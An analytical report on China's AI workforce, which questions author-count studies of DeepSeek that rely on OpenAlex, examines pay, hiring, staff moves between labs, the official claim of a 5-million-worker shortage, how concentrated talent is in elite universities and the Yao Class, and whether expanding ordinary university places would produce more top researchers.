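China's best-known AI start-ups are small companies with young staff who mostly studied in China. Outsiders have examined DeepSeek most closely, because its papers credit nearly everyone who worked on a model. Two studies of those credits argue that China can now train leading researchers without help from American universities. That is probably true, but some of the studies' most striking numbers are unreliable.

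### Who wrote DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the 223 people named on DeepSeek's five main papers up to early 2025. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that groups research papers by author, and used the institutions listed on each person's papers to infer where they had studied or worked. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, the Stanford University think tank where Zegart works, published an update that adds the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

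| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known affiliation | 201 | 271 |
| Of these, only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Of these, ever at an American institution | 49 | 80 |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |
| Mean citations of authors with an American affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |

The two researchers conclude that American universities train people who then leave the country, and that China also produces leading researchers who have never studied or worked in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a short version for policymakers, urges the US government to compete harder for talent.

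OpenAlex had no affiliation for 85 of the 356 authors. The share who never left China would be 65% if all 85 had worked only in China, and 41% if none had. The higher figure is more likely. In the 2025 study, ten authors without an affiliation averaged 4.4 papers and 8.6 citations, so they were probably junior researchers who had had little time to publish anywhere else.

Many of the authors are not researchers. On the V3 paper, 148 of the 197 authors worked purely in research and engineering. Most of the others labelled data or worked in business and compliance.

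Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The Hoover Institution treats this as evidence that America fails to keep the people it trains, but the sample included only people who had worked on a DeepSeek paper, so it left out anyone who, for example, took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google. Sheehan and Zhuang instead started with Chinese-origin researchers in America and found that 87 out of 100 were still there six years later. The update also found that people who had spent longer in America were no more likely to stay, but this result comes from the same limited sample, in which only 13 authors had spent five years or more in America.

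A share of 70.3% is surprisingly low for people who all worked on a Chinese company's models. Some authors may have been interns or employees who later moved abroad. Others were probably misidentified.

### Authors who share a name

OpenAlex uses software to decide which papers belong to the same person, and the software often makes mistakes with Chinese names because many of them look identical in the Latin alphabet. *The myth of the academic superstar* found that most of the extraordinarily productive academics it examined in another database were really several people with the same name, sometimes hundreds.

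Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked the records of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They judged OpenAlex's precision (the share of papers in a scholar's record that are theirs) to be "not high" for all three groups. OpenAlex acknowledges in *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* that its catalogue can link researchers to organisations they have no connection with.

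The DeepSeek data contain clear signs of such errors. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, a cancer centre in Houston, and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. One or two AI engineers may have worked in medicine, but OpenAlex more likely merged their records with those of doctors and biologists of the same name. An OpenAlex user reported a merger of this kind, unrelated to DeepSeek, in May 2026 (Augustyn, *Significant errors in author information*).

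Records of where DeepSeek's researchers work can be wrong. Zegart and Johnston list Wang Bingxuan, a member of DeepSeek's central team, among those who went to the United States and stayed there. But he was a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, and Tencent hired him away in late 2025, according to *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of a Chinese press report.

The other is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who, according to the study, moved back and forth between China and America. But Tech Buzz China (2026), in *Forget the Leaderboard*, a guide to ten Chinese labs and their researchers, found no time in America in his career. Liang also ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, which 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) described as the only top Chinese fund of its type whose founders had not worked for American or European funds.

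These mergers make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, since someone who never left China can be listed with a foreign affiliation from another researcher's papers. A single misattributed paper would look like a one-year stay abroad. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the United States.

OpenAlex can also err the other way, by missing time spent abroad. It splits some people's work between several records, which hides part of their careers, and it misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing. But Tech Buzz China, whose profiles include people's degrees, found that DeepSeek's core researchers had all studied in China, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who never left China is probably above 53.5%.

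### Citations and experience

Merged records inflate citation counts too. The Hoover Institution calls the 80 authors with an American affiliation the most accomplished group at DeepSeek because they average 4,108 citations. But a record that combines two people has more affiliations and more citations than either person alone, so authors with American affiliations would look more accomplished even if their time in America had made no difference.

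A few highly cited researchers can also raise an average. If five of the 80 had 40,000 citations each, the other 75 would average about 1,700. In 2025 the authors with an American affiliation had a mean of about 2,200 citations but a median of 565.

The rise in the median citation count for all authors, from 249 to 681, is poor evidence that DeepSeek's staff became more experienced. OpenAlex gives every author full credit for a paper's citations, so a single paper with 432 citations would add the whole difference to the total of everyone listed on it, including data labellers. According to the update, part of the rise came from DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, so a fairer test would exclude them.

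Zegart and Johnston used citations to dispute the popular idea that DeepSeek had succeeded with beginners. The 31 people who had worked on all five papers, whom they call the Key Team, had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 authors of OpenAI's report on its o1 model. But this compares DeepSeek's most central people with everyone credited at OpenAI. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, below OpenAI's. (The update puts the Key Team's 2025 median at "roughly 700", so its reported rise to 1,200 is also uncertain.)

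Figures on age and education support the popular idea. *DeepSeek Before V4* reports that of the 172 researchers who contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models, over 70% were under 30 and over 70% had no doctorate. The two accounts do not completely contradict each other, because a 27-year-old can easily have several hundred citations from one popular paper. But OpenAlex's median of 24 publications per author is hard to believe for such a young group. Most of DeepSeek's researchers seem to have been talented people with little experience working elsewhere.

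### Staff at other labs

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of Alibaba's Qwen team, ByteDance, Moonshot or Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Some start-ups have released basic staff figures because they wanted to sell shares. MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025, nearly 74% of them in research and development, according to Deep News' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025). Liu (2026), a writer whom Moonshot let interview its staff freely, counted just over 300 employees there.

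| Company | Staff | Age | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | about 200 | over 70% of 172 model authors under 30 | early 2026 |
| Moonshot | just over 300 | average under 30 | March 2026 |
| MiniMax | 385 | average 29 | September 2025 |
| Zhipu | 1,094 | not stated | December 2025 |

The four companies together employed about 2,000 people, including sales and office staff. That number equals about 1% of the 185,000 computer science graduates that Loyalka's team estimated China produced each year in the 2010s, so a shortage of graduates is very unlikely to limit these labs.

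Staff numbers can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to the supply of talent. Caixin Global's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reported that Zhipu's workforce shrank from about 1,000 to about 800 by mid-2025, after DeepSeek's success hurt its business. The workforce then grew by over a third in six months.

Tech Buzz China's guide has the widest evidence on education. About 63% of the researchers it tracks at the ten labs have a Chinese school or university in their profiles. The true share could be higher, because some profiles may be incomplete. But the guide tracks prominent people, who are more likely than junior staff to have worked abroad. Their most common link to a Western lab is Microsoft Research Asia, whose staff in Beijing are mostly Chinese, so even the "foreign" experience of leading staff was often gained in China.

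### Hiring straight from university

Before 2025 DeepSeek hired new graduates and gave permanent jobs to interns, but almost never recruited experienced people. In his 2024 interview with Lily Yu, Liang said DeepSeek relied on young people from China while rivals spent heavily on returnees. He said the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but "maybe we can create such people ourselves", according to Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*.

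Other Chinese labs also ask for less experience than American ones. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. These companies required an average of 1.6 years of work experience, compared with 5.5 years at leading American labs.

About half of that gap arises because the researchers counted jobs with no stated minimum, including those reserved for students about to graduate, as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that did state a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years and the American average was still 5.5. The remaining gap of about two years is large for such a young field. But advertisements show only what companies ask for, and labs may hire people with much more experience than that.

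Nearly 20% of the Chinese labs' open engineering jobs were campus posts, meant for people leaving university. ByteDance's Top Seed programme is for current students and recent graduates. The Chinese government encourages this kind of recruitment and wants every graduate looking for work to receive at least five job listings. Wu and colleagues noted that favouring recent graduates in this way might be illegal in the United States.

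Campus recruitment suits China because its universities select students better than they teach them, and a lab can do the teaching itself. Some students stand out well before university. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, got into Tsinghua through his high school's programme for the informatics olympiad, a programming contest, according to Caixin Global's *The Rock Music Aficionado Behind China's Moonshot AI* (2026).

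In 2025, top AI graduates of elite universities could earn 600,000 to 1 million yuan a year ($84,000 to $140,000), according to *Universities rush to offer AI majors* (Zou, 2025). This figure doesn't separate doctorates from lower degrees, and DeepSeek, at least, evidently did not require a doctorate.

### Pay and moves between companies

A few years at a leading lab can multiply a researcher's pay by ten, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The article is based on a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, which relied partly on a recruiter.

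| Group | Yearly pay in yuan | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| New AI trainers in Hubei province (median) | about 94,000 | Zou |
| AI workers in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou (average) | about 216,000 | Zou |
| Top AI graduates of elite universities | 600,000 to 1 million | Zou |
| Core specialists at ByteDance Seed, DeepSeek and Moonshot, three to five years' experience | 10 million or more | ChinaTechNews |
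| Senior DeepSeek researchers, offers from rivals | 20 million or more | ChinaTechNews |

The figures in the last two rows include shares, whose value may fall, and recruiters have an interest in making offers sound high. These figures also apply to very few people. Zhipu's total pay for 2025, including shares, averaged about 1.2 million yuan per employee, so packages of 10 million yuan cannot be normal even at a leading lab.

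Pay for top engineers jumped in late 2025. A large technology company offered to triple the salaries of core engineers at AI model start-ups, which had to raise their own offers to keep them. Over the following year, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the big technology companies. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's main AI research team. About 30 of them joined Tencent, and a smaller group went to Alibaba.

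It is hard to tell whether 70 departures is a lot without knowing how many people worked at Seed. It would be 7% of a team of 1,000, which is normal turnover for a year at many companies, but 23% of a team of 300. The seniority of those who left matters more than their number. They include Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's basic research on computer vision and now runs a Tencent team for models that handle images as well as text.

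Other companies also lost senior people. Lin Junyang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, left to found a start-up, and the head of Qwen's post-training (the later stage of a model's training) went with him. Wu Tian left Baidu after nearly two decades to lead an AI institute at Sany, a heavy machinery maker. Tencent gained researchers from ByteDance but lost a chief research scientist, Pang Tianyu, less than nine months after he joined.

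Most of these moves do not change how many researchers China has. They can help the country, because researchers take practical knowledge with them and a method discovered at one lab soon reaches its rivals. The lab they leave may still lose months of work. A researcher who moves to a machinery company no longer helps build the most advanced models, but may do more for Chinese industry.

DeepSeek has lost fewer people than the giants, but its reputation for stability is somewhat exaggerated. The recruiter told Tech Planet that core members had rarely left until a single recent exit, but *DeepSeek Before V4* names four who had left by about March 2026. Three of them, Wang Bingxuan, Guo Daya and Ruan Chong, belong to the Key Team of 31, which therefore lost about a tenth of its members in little more than a year.

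The Hoover Institution's finding that the Key Team "held steady in size" cannot show that its members stayed at DeepSeek. Everyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so the 31 people should be the same ones as in 2025. But DeepSeek evidently kept crediting Ruan after he left in early 2025.

DeepSeek tried to keep its researchers with good working conditions. Most go home between six and seven in the evening, and they have no formal deadlines or performance reviews. Liang believes that nobody does good work for more than six to eight hours a day and that tired people waste scarce computing time. But DeepSeek had never taken outside investment, so its staff could not tell what their shares were worth while rivals were going public. In May 2026 Liang told investors that keeping the team together was "our biggest risk", according to Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek's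 Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale*. The company then reportedly completed the largest funding round in Chinese AI history.

### Five million missing workers

China is short of more than 5 million AI workers, according to a figure Zou attributes to the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security. Yet many graduates struggle to find work. Caixin Global's *Coding Jobs No Longer Sure Thing for U.S.-Educated Chinese* (2025) reported that in early 2024, job openings in China's internet, e-commerce, software and IT services industries fell by over 20%, and openings for graduates fell by nearly 30%.

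The 5 million figure cannot be a count of vacancies at AI companies. According to Zou's article, China had over 4,500 such companies, so each would need an average of about 1,100 more people, roughly the whole staff of Zhipu. Paying 5 million people 14,000 yuan a month, the average for AI work in second-tier cities such as Suzhou, would cost 840 billion yuan a year. That is more than the value of China's whole core AI industry, which is less than 600 billion yuan by Zou's figure.

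Zou's article gives no method for the estimate. Figures like this are usually a forecast of how many workers the economy will need, minus the number who have the right skills. The forecaster must decide which jobs count as AI work and how quickly hospitals, factories and banks will adopt AI. Suppose the forecast is 6 million jobs and there are 1 million qualified people, a gap of 5 million. If employers need only 4 million workers, the gap falls to 3 million, even though the number of qualified people is the same.

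Forecasts of how many workers companies need also don't show how many jobs they are offering. A factory manager may say the company needs ten AI engineers but have no money to hire any. If employers wanted to hire 5 million more people at current wages, pay should be rising at every level and new graduates should have several offers each. Instead, pay has risen sharply for a small group with rare experience, while openings for beginners have fallen.

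A job fair in Beijing in May 2024 gives a better measure of real demand. At the fair, 53 companies advertised 794 AI jobs and nearly 600 people applied, or about 1.3 jobs per applicant. Some applicants may still not have found work, because companies may reject most of the people who apply. An executive in Shandong told reporters that offers of 30,000 yuan a month often failed to attract ideal candidates. That is well above the average in Beijing, so the shortage was probably of skills rather than applicants.

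Part of the problem is that many of the new AI programmes lack teachers or equipment. A student at a lesser-known university in Zhejiang said her computer science classmates rushed to switch to AI because it "sounded futuristic". Meng Yu, who teaches computer vision in Fujian, thinks only the top computer science departments have the staff and students for a serious AI degree. Elsewhere, he said, students learn a little of everything but master none of it.

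Poor training cannot fully explain the bad job market for computer science graduates in China, because the market was also bad in America, where students had done much better in Loyalka's exam. Recent computer science graduates in America had an unemployment rate of 6.1% in early 2025, among the highest of any subject. Companies in both countries had less need for beginners.

The leading labs hire beginners, but not many. If a fifth of the 1,604 job advertisements that Wu and colleagues collected were for campus posts, that would be about 320 across six companies, although one advertisement can cover several jobs. The severe shortage is of people who have already helped to train a large model. Only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to do much of that training, according to Tech Planet's recruiter. If each wanted 500 more of these specialists, they would need 6,000 in total,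 or about 0.1% of the official gap. Another AI degree programme would do little to supply them, because that experience is hard to get outside those companies.

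## How concentrated the talent is

The leading Chinese labs need a few thousand experienced people, so a handful of very good universities could in principle train them all. Tsinghua University trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other university, but it accounts for only about 8% of those with Chinese first degrees. MIT's share of those with American first degrees is about the same.

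Talent is concentrated when a few universities, cities or employers account for a large share of a country's researchers. World rankings are a poor measure of concentration, because a big country can fill the top places even if its researchers come from many universities.

### Universities

The Economist found that nine of the ten universities that trained the most NeurIPS 2025 authors as undergraduates are Chinese. Dividing each university's share of authors by its country's share is a fairer way than this ranking to compare how much China and America depend on a few elite universities.

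| | Tsinghua | MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all authors | 4% | 1% |
| Country's share of all authors | 51% | 12% |
| University's share of its country's authors | 7.8% | 8.3% |

By this measure China's talent is no more concentrated than America's, and Tsinghua is simply a larger source. The near-perfect match is partly luck, because The Economist rounded its percentages to whole numbers. MIT's 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would be 4% to 12.5% of American-origin authors.

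China's nine places in the top ten also result largely from its size. Chinese-origin authors make up 51% of all authors, so a Chinese university needs to train only about 2% of that group to match MIT's share of about 1% of all authors.

Tsinghua trained 4% of all authors and none of the other eight universities can have trained more, so the nine together trained at most 36%. Chinese-origin authors make up 51% of the total, so at least 29% of them studied elsewhere, or about a fifth if Tsinghua's true share was close to 4.5%. The real proportion is probably much higher, because the other eight are unlikely to have all matched Tsinghua.

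### Employers

The Carnegie Endowment's study also ranked institutions. The ranking must be of workplaces, because Google, which awards no degrees, came first in 2022. 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, also describes it that way, but Ma and Yang describe South Korea's KAIST as third in "producing" talent.

| Rank | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | Peking University |
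| 2 | Tsinghua | Tsinghua |
| 3 | MIT | KAIST |
| 4 | Stanford | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 5 | Carnegie Mellon | MIT |
| 6 | Microsoft | Stanford |
| 7 | Meta | Google |
| 8 | Peking University | University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) |
| 9 | UC Berkeley | Zhejiang University |
| 10 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign |

American institutions held eight of the ten places in 2022 and four in 2025, while Chinese institutions rose from two to five. The number of companies among them fell from three to one.

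Google's fall to seventh may be partly due to the change of data source between the two editions. AI World, which counted the affiliations on accepted papers, ranked Google second at the same conference, behind Tsinghua and ahead of Peking University, according to KrASIA. Company staff may be less likely to complete the online career profiles that Ma and Yang used. A student interning at Google may also list Google on a paper but their university on their profile.

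Tsinghua also came first at ICLR in April 2026, appearing on 332 of more than 5,000 accepted papers, or about 6%. Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT each had roughly half as many, the South China Morning Post reported. Tsinghua supplied the first author for 174 of its papers, so other institutions led nearly half of them.

Tsinghua leads MIT by about two to one in papers and four to one in first degrees, though the two conferences are not strictly comparable. MIT does better as a workplace than as a source of first degrees because it recruits many people who took their first degree elsewhere, including in China.

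CSRankings ranks university departments by counting their professors' papers at selective conferences. Its 2026 AI list put Tsinghua first, Peking University second and Carnegie Mellon third, with seven Chinese institutions in the top ten (Ngo (2026), in *China’s Tsinghua University named world’s best for AI*).

None of these rankings gives an employer's share of its country's researchers. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (Zhang, 2025) reports that a survey of AI research between 2015 and 2024 found 52,000 researchers in China. 网易's account of the same survey adds figures for the United States, which had 63,000 researchers in total.

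| Employer | AI researchers | Share of country's total |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 3,453 | 6.6% |
| Tsinghua | 2,667 | 5.1% |
| Peking University | 2,123 | 4.1% |
| Tencent | 992 | 1.9% |
| Alibaba | 633 | 1.2% |
| Google | 2,569 | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2,461 | 3.9% |
| Stanford | 2,385 | 3.8% |
| MIT | 2,191 | 3.5% |

China's talent looks slightly more concentrated on these figures, though the Academy is a network of more than 100 institutes rather than one workplace. The two countries differ more in the kind of employer. Google and Microsoft together employ 8% of America's researchers, while Tencent and Alibaba employ 3% of China's.

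The American shares are doubtful because Digital Science counted only 14,000 active AI researchers in the United States. By that count, Google alone would have 18% of them. Head counts also understate the importance of small labs with a large influence on the field, such as DeepSeek.

### Cities

Nobody seems to have published the share of leading researchers in each Chinese city. Phoenix Weekly's *海淀最值钱的“土特产”：科技大佬* (2026) argues that China's AI talent clusters in Haidian, the Beijing district that contains Tsinghua and Peking University, but it gives no figures.

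The head counts give a rough estimate of geographic concentration. Tsinghua and Peking University, both based in Beijing, together employ 9% of China's AI researchers, though both also have graduate schools in Shenzhen. Stanford and Google, neighbours in California, together employ 8% of America's, though many of Google's researchers work elsewhere. Beijing's total share must be well above 9%, since Moonshot, ByteDance and much of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are also there.

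Beijing is the largest centre but has strong rivals. The other three Chinese universities in the Carnegie top ten are in Shanghai, Hefei and Hangzhou. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou, MiniMax is in Shanghai and Tencent is in Shenzhen.

### Olympiads and the Yao Class

China selects some of its future researchers long before they finish school. Pupils who do well in the science olympiads, national contests in subjects such as mathematics and programming, can win a university place without taking the *gaokao*. The best-known computing programme for these students is Tsinghua's Yao Class.

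Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000, left Princeton to teach at Tsinghua in 2004. He meant to train doctoral students but found that China's undergraduate computer science teaching lagged behind, so he started an undergraduate class in 2005, according to 最人物's *日薪5500元，中国最贵年轻人，挤入一个班* (2026). Most of its students are olympiad gold medallists, top *gaokao* scorers or people who passed a second selection after arriving at Tsinghua.

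Tsinghua University's *2023年清华大学计算机科学实验班（姚班）选拔方案* sets out the route for school leavers:

1. The student applies online and names Tsinghua as first choice.
2. A panel of experts reads the applications and picks the best.
3. Those students sit a test that Tsinghua runs itself.
4. Students who pass join the class if Tsinghua also admits them in the normal way, through the *gaokao* or exam-free admission.

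The second selection is also competitive. In 2014 the class took 30 new students, and more than 150 freshmen from other departments applied to transfer into it (Tsinghua University's *Yao Class Welcomes Freshman 2014* (2014)). In spring 2020 nearly 20 exam-free students sat in on one of Yao's courses before enrolling (Tsinghua University's *交叉信息研究院年报2020*).

Mathematics has an even longer track, Tsinghua's eight-year Qiu class, whose students skip the usual exams, Caixin Global (2025) reported. The class is named after the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau (Qiu Chengtong in Mandarin). Some middle schools now run junior versions meant to spare children endless contest problems, but one mother told Caixin Global that applicants still need olympiad mathematics to pass the selection exam.

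Yao Class students spend two years on foundations and two on specialised courses and research, with all the main courses in English. By December 2023 they had written 485 papers as undergraduates, 376 of them as main or corresponding authors, according to Tsinghua's 2024 guide for applicants. Some therefore count as "leading researchers" before they graduate.

According to the guide, the Yao Class had 587 graduates in 16 years, or about 37 a year. More recent totals range from about 750 to more than 840, perhaps because some include Tsinghua's separate AI class, which merged with the Yao Class in 2022.

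Most graduates went on to further study, often at Princeton, Stanford or MIT. At least 36 of the 587 had become university teachers, nearly 20 of them in China, including Hong Kong. The guide profiles ten of these academics. Nine earned doctorates in the United States, and six of the nine still worked there.

Other graduates of the class work for rival companies in China and the United States. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, Chen Lijie works on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, and Wu Zuofan and Ren Zhizhou are at DeepSeek.

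Of the students who graduated from USTC's school for gifted young people between 2016 and 2020, 44% went to graduate school in China and 35% went to graduate school abroad (USTC's *Alumni*). In 2023, about three quarters of the Tsinghua graduates who continued their studies stayed in China, judging by figures in *College students overwhelmingly opting for postgraduate studies* (Zhao, 2024).

The popular Chinese slogan crediting the Yao Class with "half of global AI" is rhetoric rather than statistics, according to the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *從OpenAI、DeepSeek到AI 北京清華「姚班」專出頂尖人才* (2026). Even if all 840 graduates had written a paper for NeurIPS 2025, they would have been 3% of its authors and about 6% of those with Chinese first degrees. Lists of famous alumni can also include people who weren't in the class. 愛傳媒 lists Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, but according to 最人物 he studied in Tsinghua's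 ordinary computer science department.

It is hard to say how much the class improves its students, since they were exceptional when they arrived. Graduates also help one another by advising on projects and sharing money and contacts, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI ambitions are being propelled by 75-year-old Harvard grad*. Comparing freshmen who narrowly won a transfer into the class with those who narrowly missed one would help separate the effects of teaching and contacts from talent, but nobody seems to have published such a study.

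### Would doubling ordinary places produce more top researchers?

Suppose China doubled the number of computing places at its ordinary universities and left the elite ones alone. The effect on leading researchers would depend on two numbers:

growth in leading researchers = share who come from ordinary universities × relative success rate of the extra students

The relative success rate is 1 if the extra students are as likely as the present ones to become leading researchers, and 0 if none of them do. If 30% of leading researchers come from ordinary universities and the rate is 0.5, doubling the places at those universities would produce 15% more leading researchers. With 10% and 0.2, it would produce 2% more. The share from ordinary universities is uncertain, because many of the researchers who studied outside the top nine universities went to other elite ones.

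The success rate is probably low. The *gaokao* and the olympiads already send most of the strongest candidates to selective universities. Most other candidates also get a college place, so many of the extra computing students would otherwise have studied another subject. Students with a gift for computing had probably chosen it already.

The extra courses might not prepare students for research either. Chinese universities opened more than 2,300 undergraduate AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, but only 350 were at elite institutions, according to MacroPolo's *How Realistic Are Chinese University AI Ambitions?* (2023). Most of the new programmes taught students to apply existing AI in a particular industry, such as construction or manufacturing.

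Employers also pay more for people from selective programmes and labs. In Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China’s Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom*, a start-up founder said that PhD graduates from top labs at Tsinghua and Peking University can earn several million yuan a year at big technology companies. One Yao Class student posted what appeared to be an internship offer of 5,500 yuan a day, while interns at AI companies usually get 500 to 1,000. The offer is unconfirmed, but companies would not need to pay such a premium if ordinary graduates could do the same work.

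History points the same way, since China's lead over America in NeurIPS authors has grown much faster than its lead in degrees.

The Economist, by contrast, argues that "scale matters" because a large pool of researchers makes breakthroughs more likely and helps new technology to spread. Ma makes a similar case in the *Washington Post*, noting that China awarded about 1.7 million science and engineering bachelor's degrees in 2020, compared with America's 500,000, and calling this advantage very hard to copy, according to iFeng's summary. Neither tests whether the extra graduates become researchers.

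The wider pool probably contains some talented people whom the exams missed. Provincial quotas keep some strong students out of elite universities, and others develop late. The national postgraduate exam gives graduates of ordinary universities a second chance to enter a top one, for a master's degree. But this route produces more researchers only if the top universities have supervisors and places for them.

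More graduates would also mean more engineers. Experts cited by 愛傳媒 stress that a few brilliant people cannot win in AI without large engineering teams, computing power and data. They are right, but the leading labs are so small that a general shortage of graduates would not hold them back. Extra engineers would do more for the factories, hospitals and software companies that use AI, though demand there is uncertain. MacroPolo found in 2023 that many Chinese factories were not yet digital enough to use the specialists universities were training.

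Doubling places at ordinary universities would therefore probably add a few per cent to the number of top researchers, and perhaps 10 or 15% if the exams miss a lot of talent. China's plan to expand its Double First-Class universities is more promising, because the students who now narrowly miss a place there are stronger than those who would fill the extra ordinary places, and they would study closer to active research groups. But Loyalka found in tests that elite universities mostly select good students rather than improve them more than other universities do. If that is still true, many of the extra students will get a more prestigious degree without becoming better researchers.
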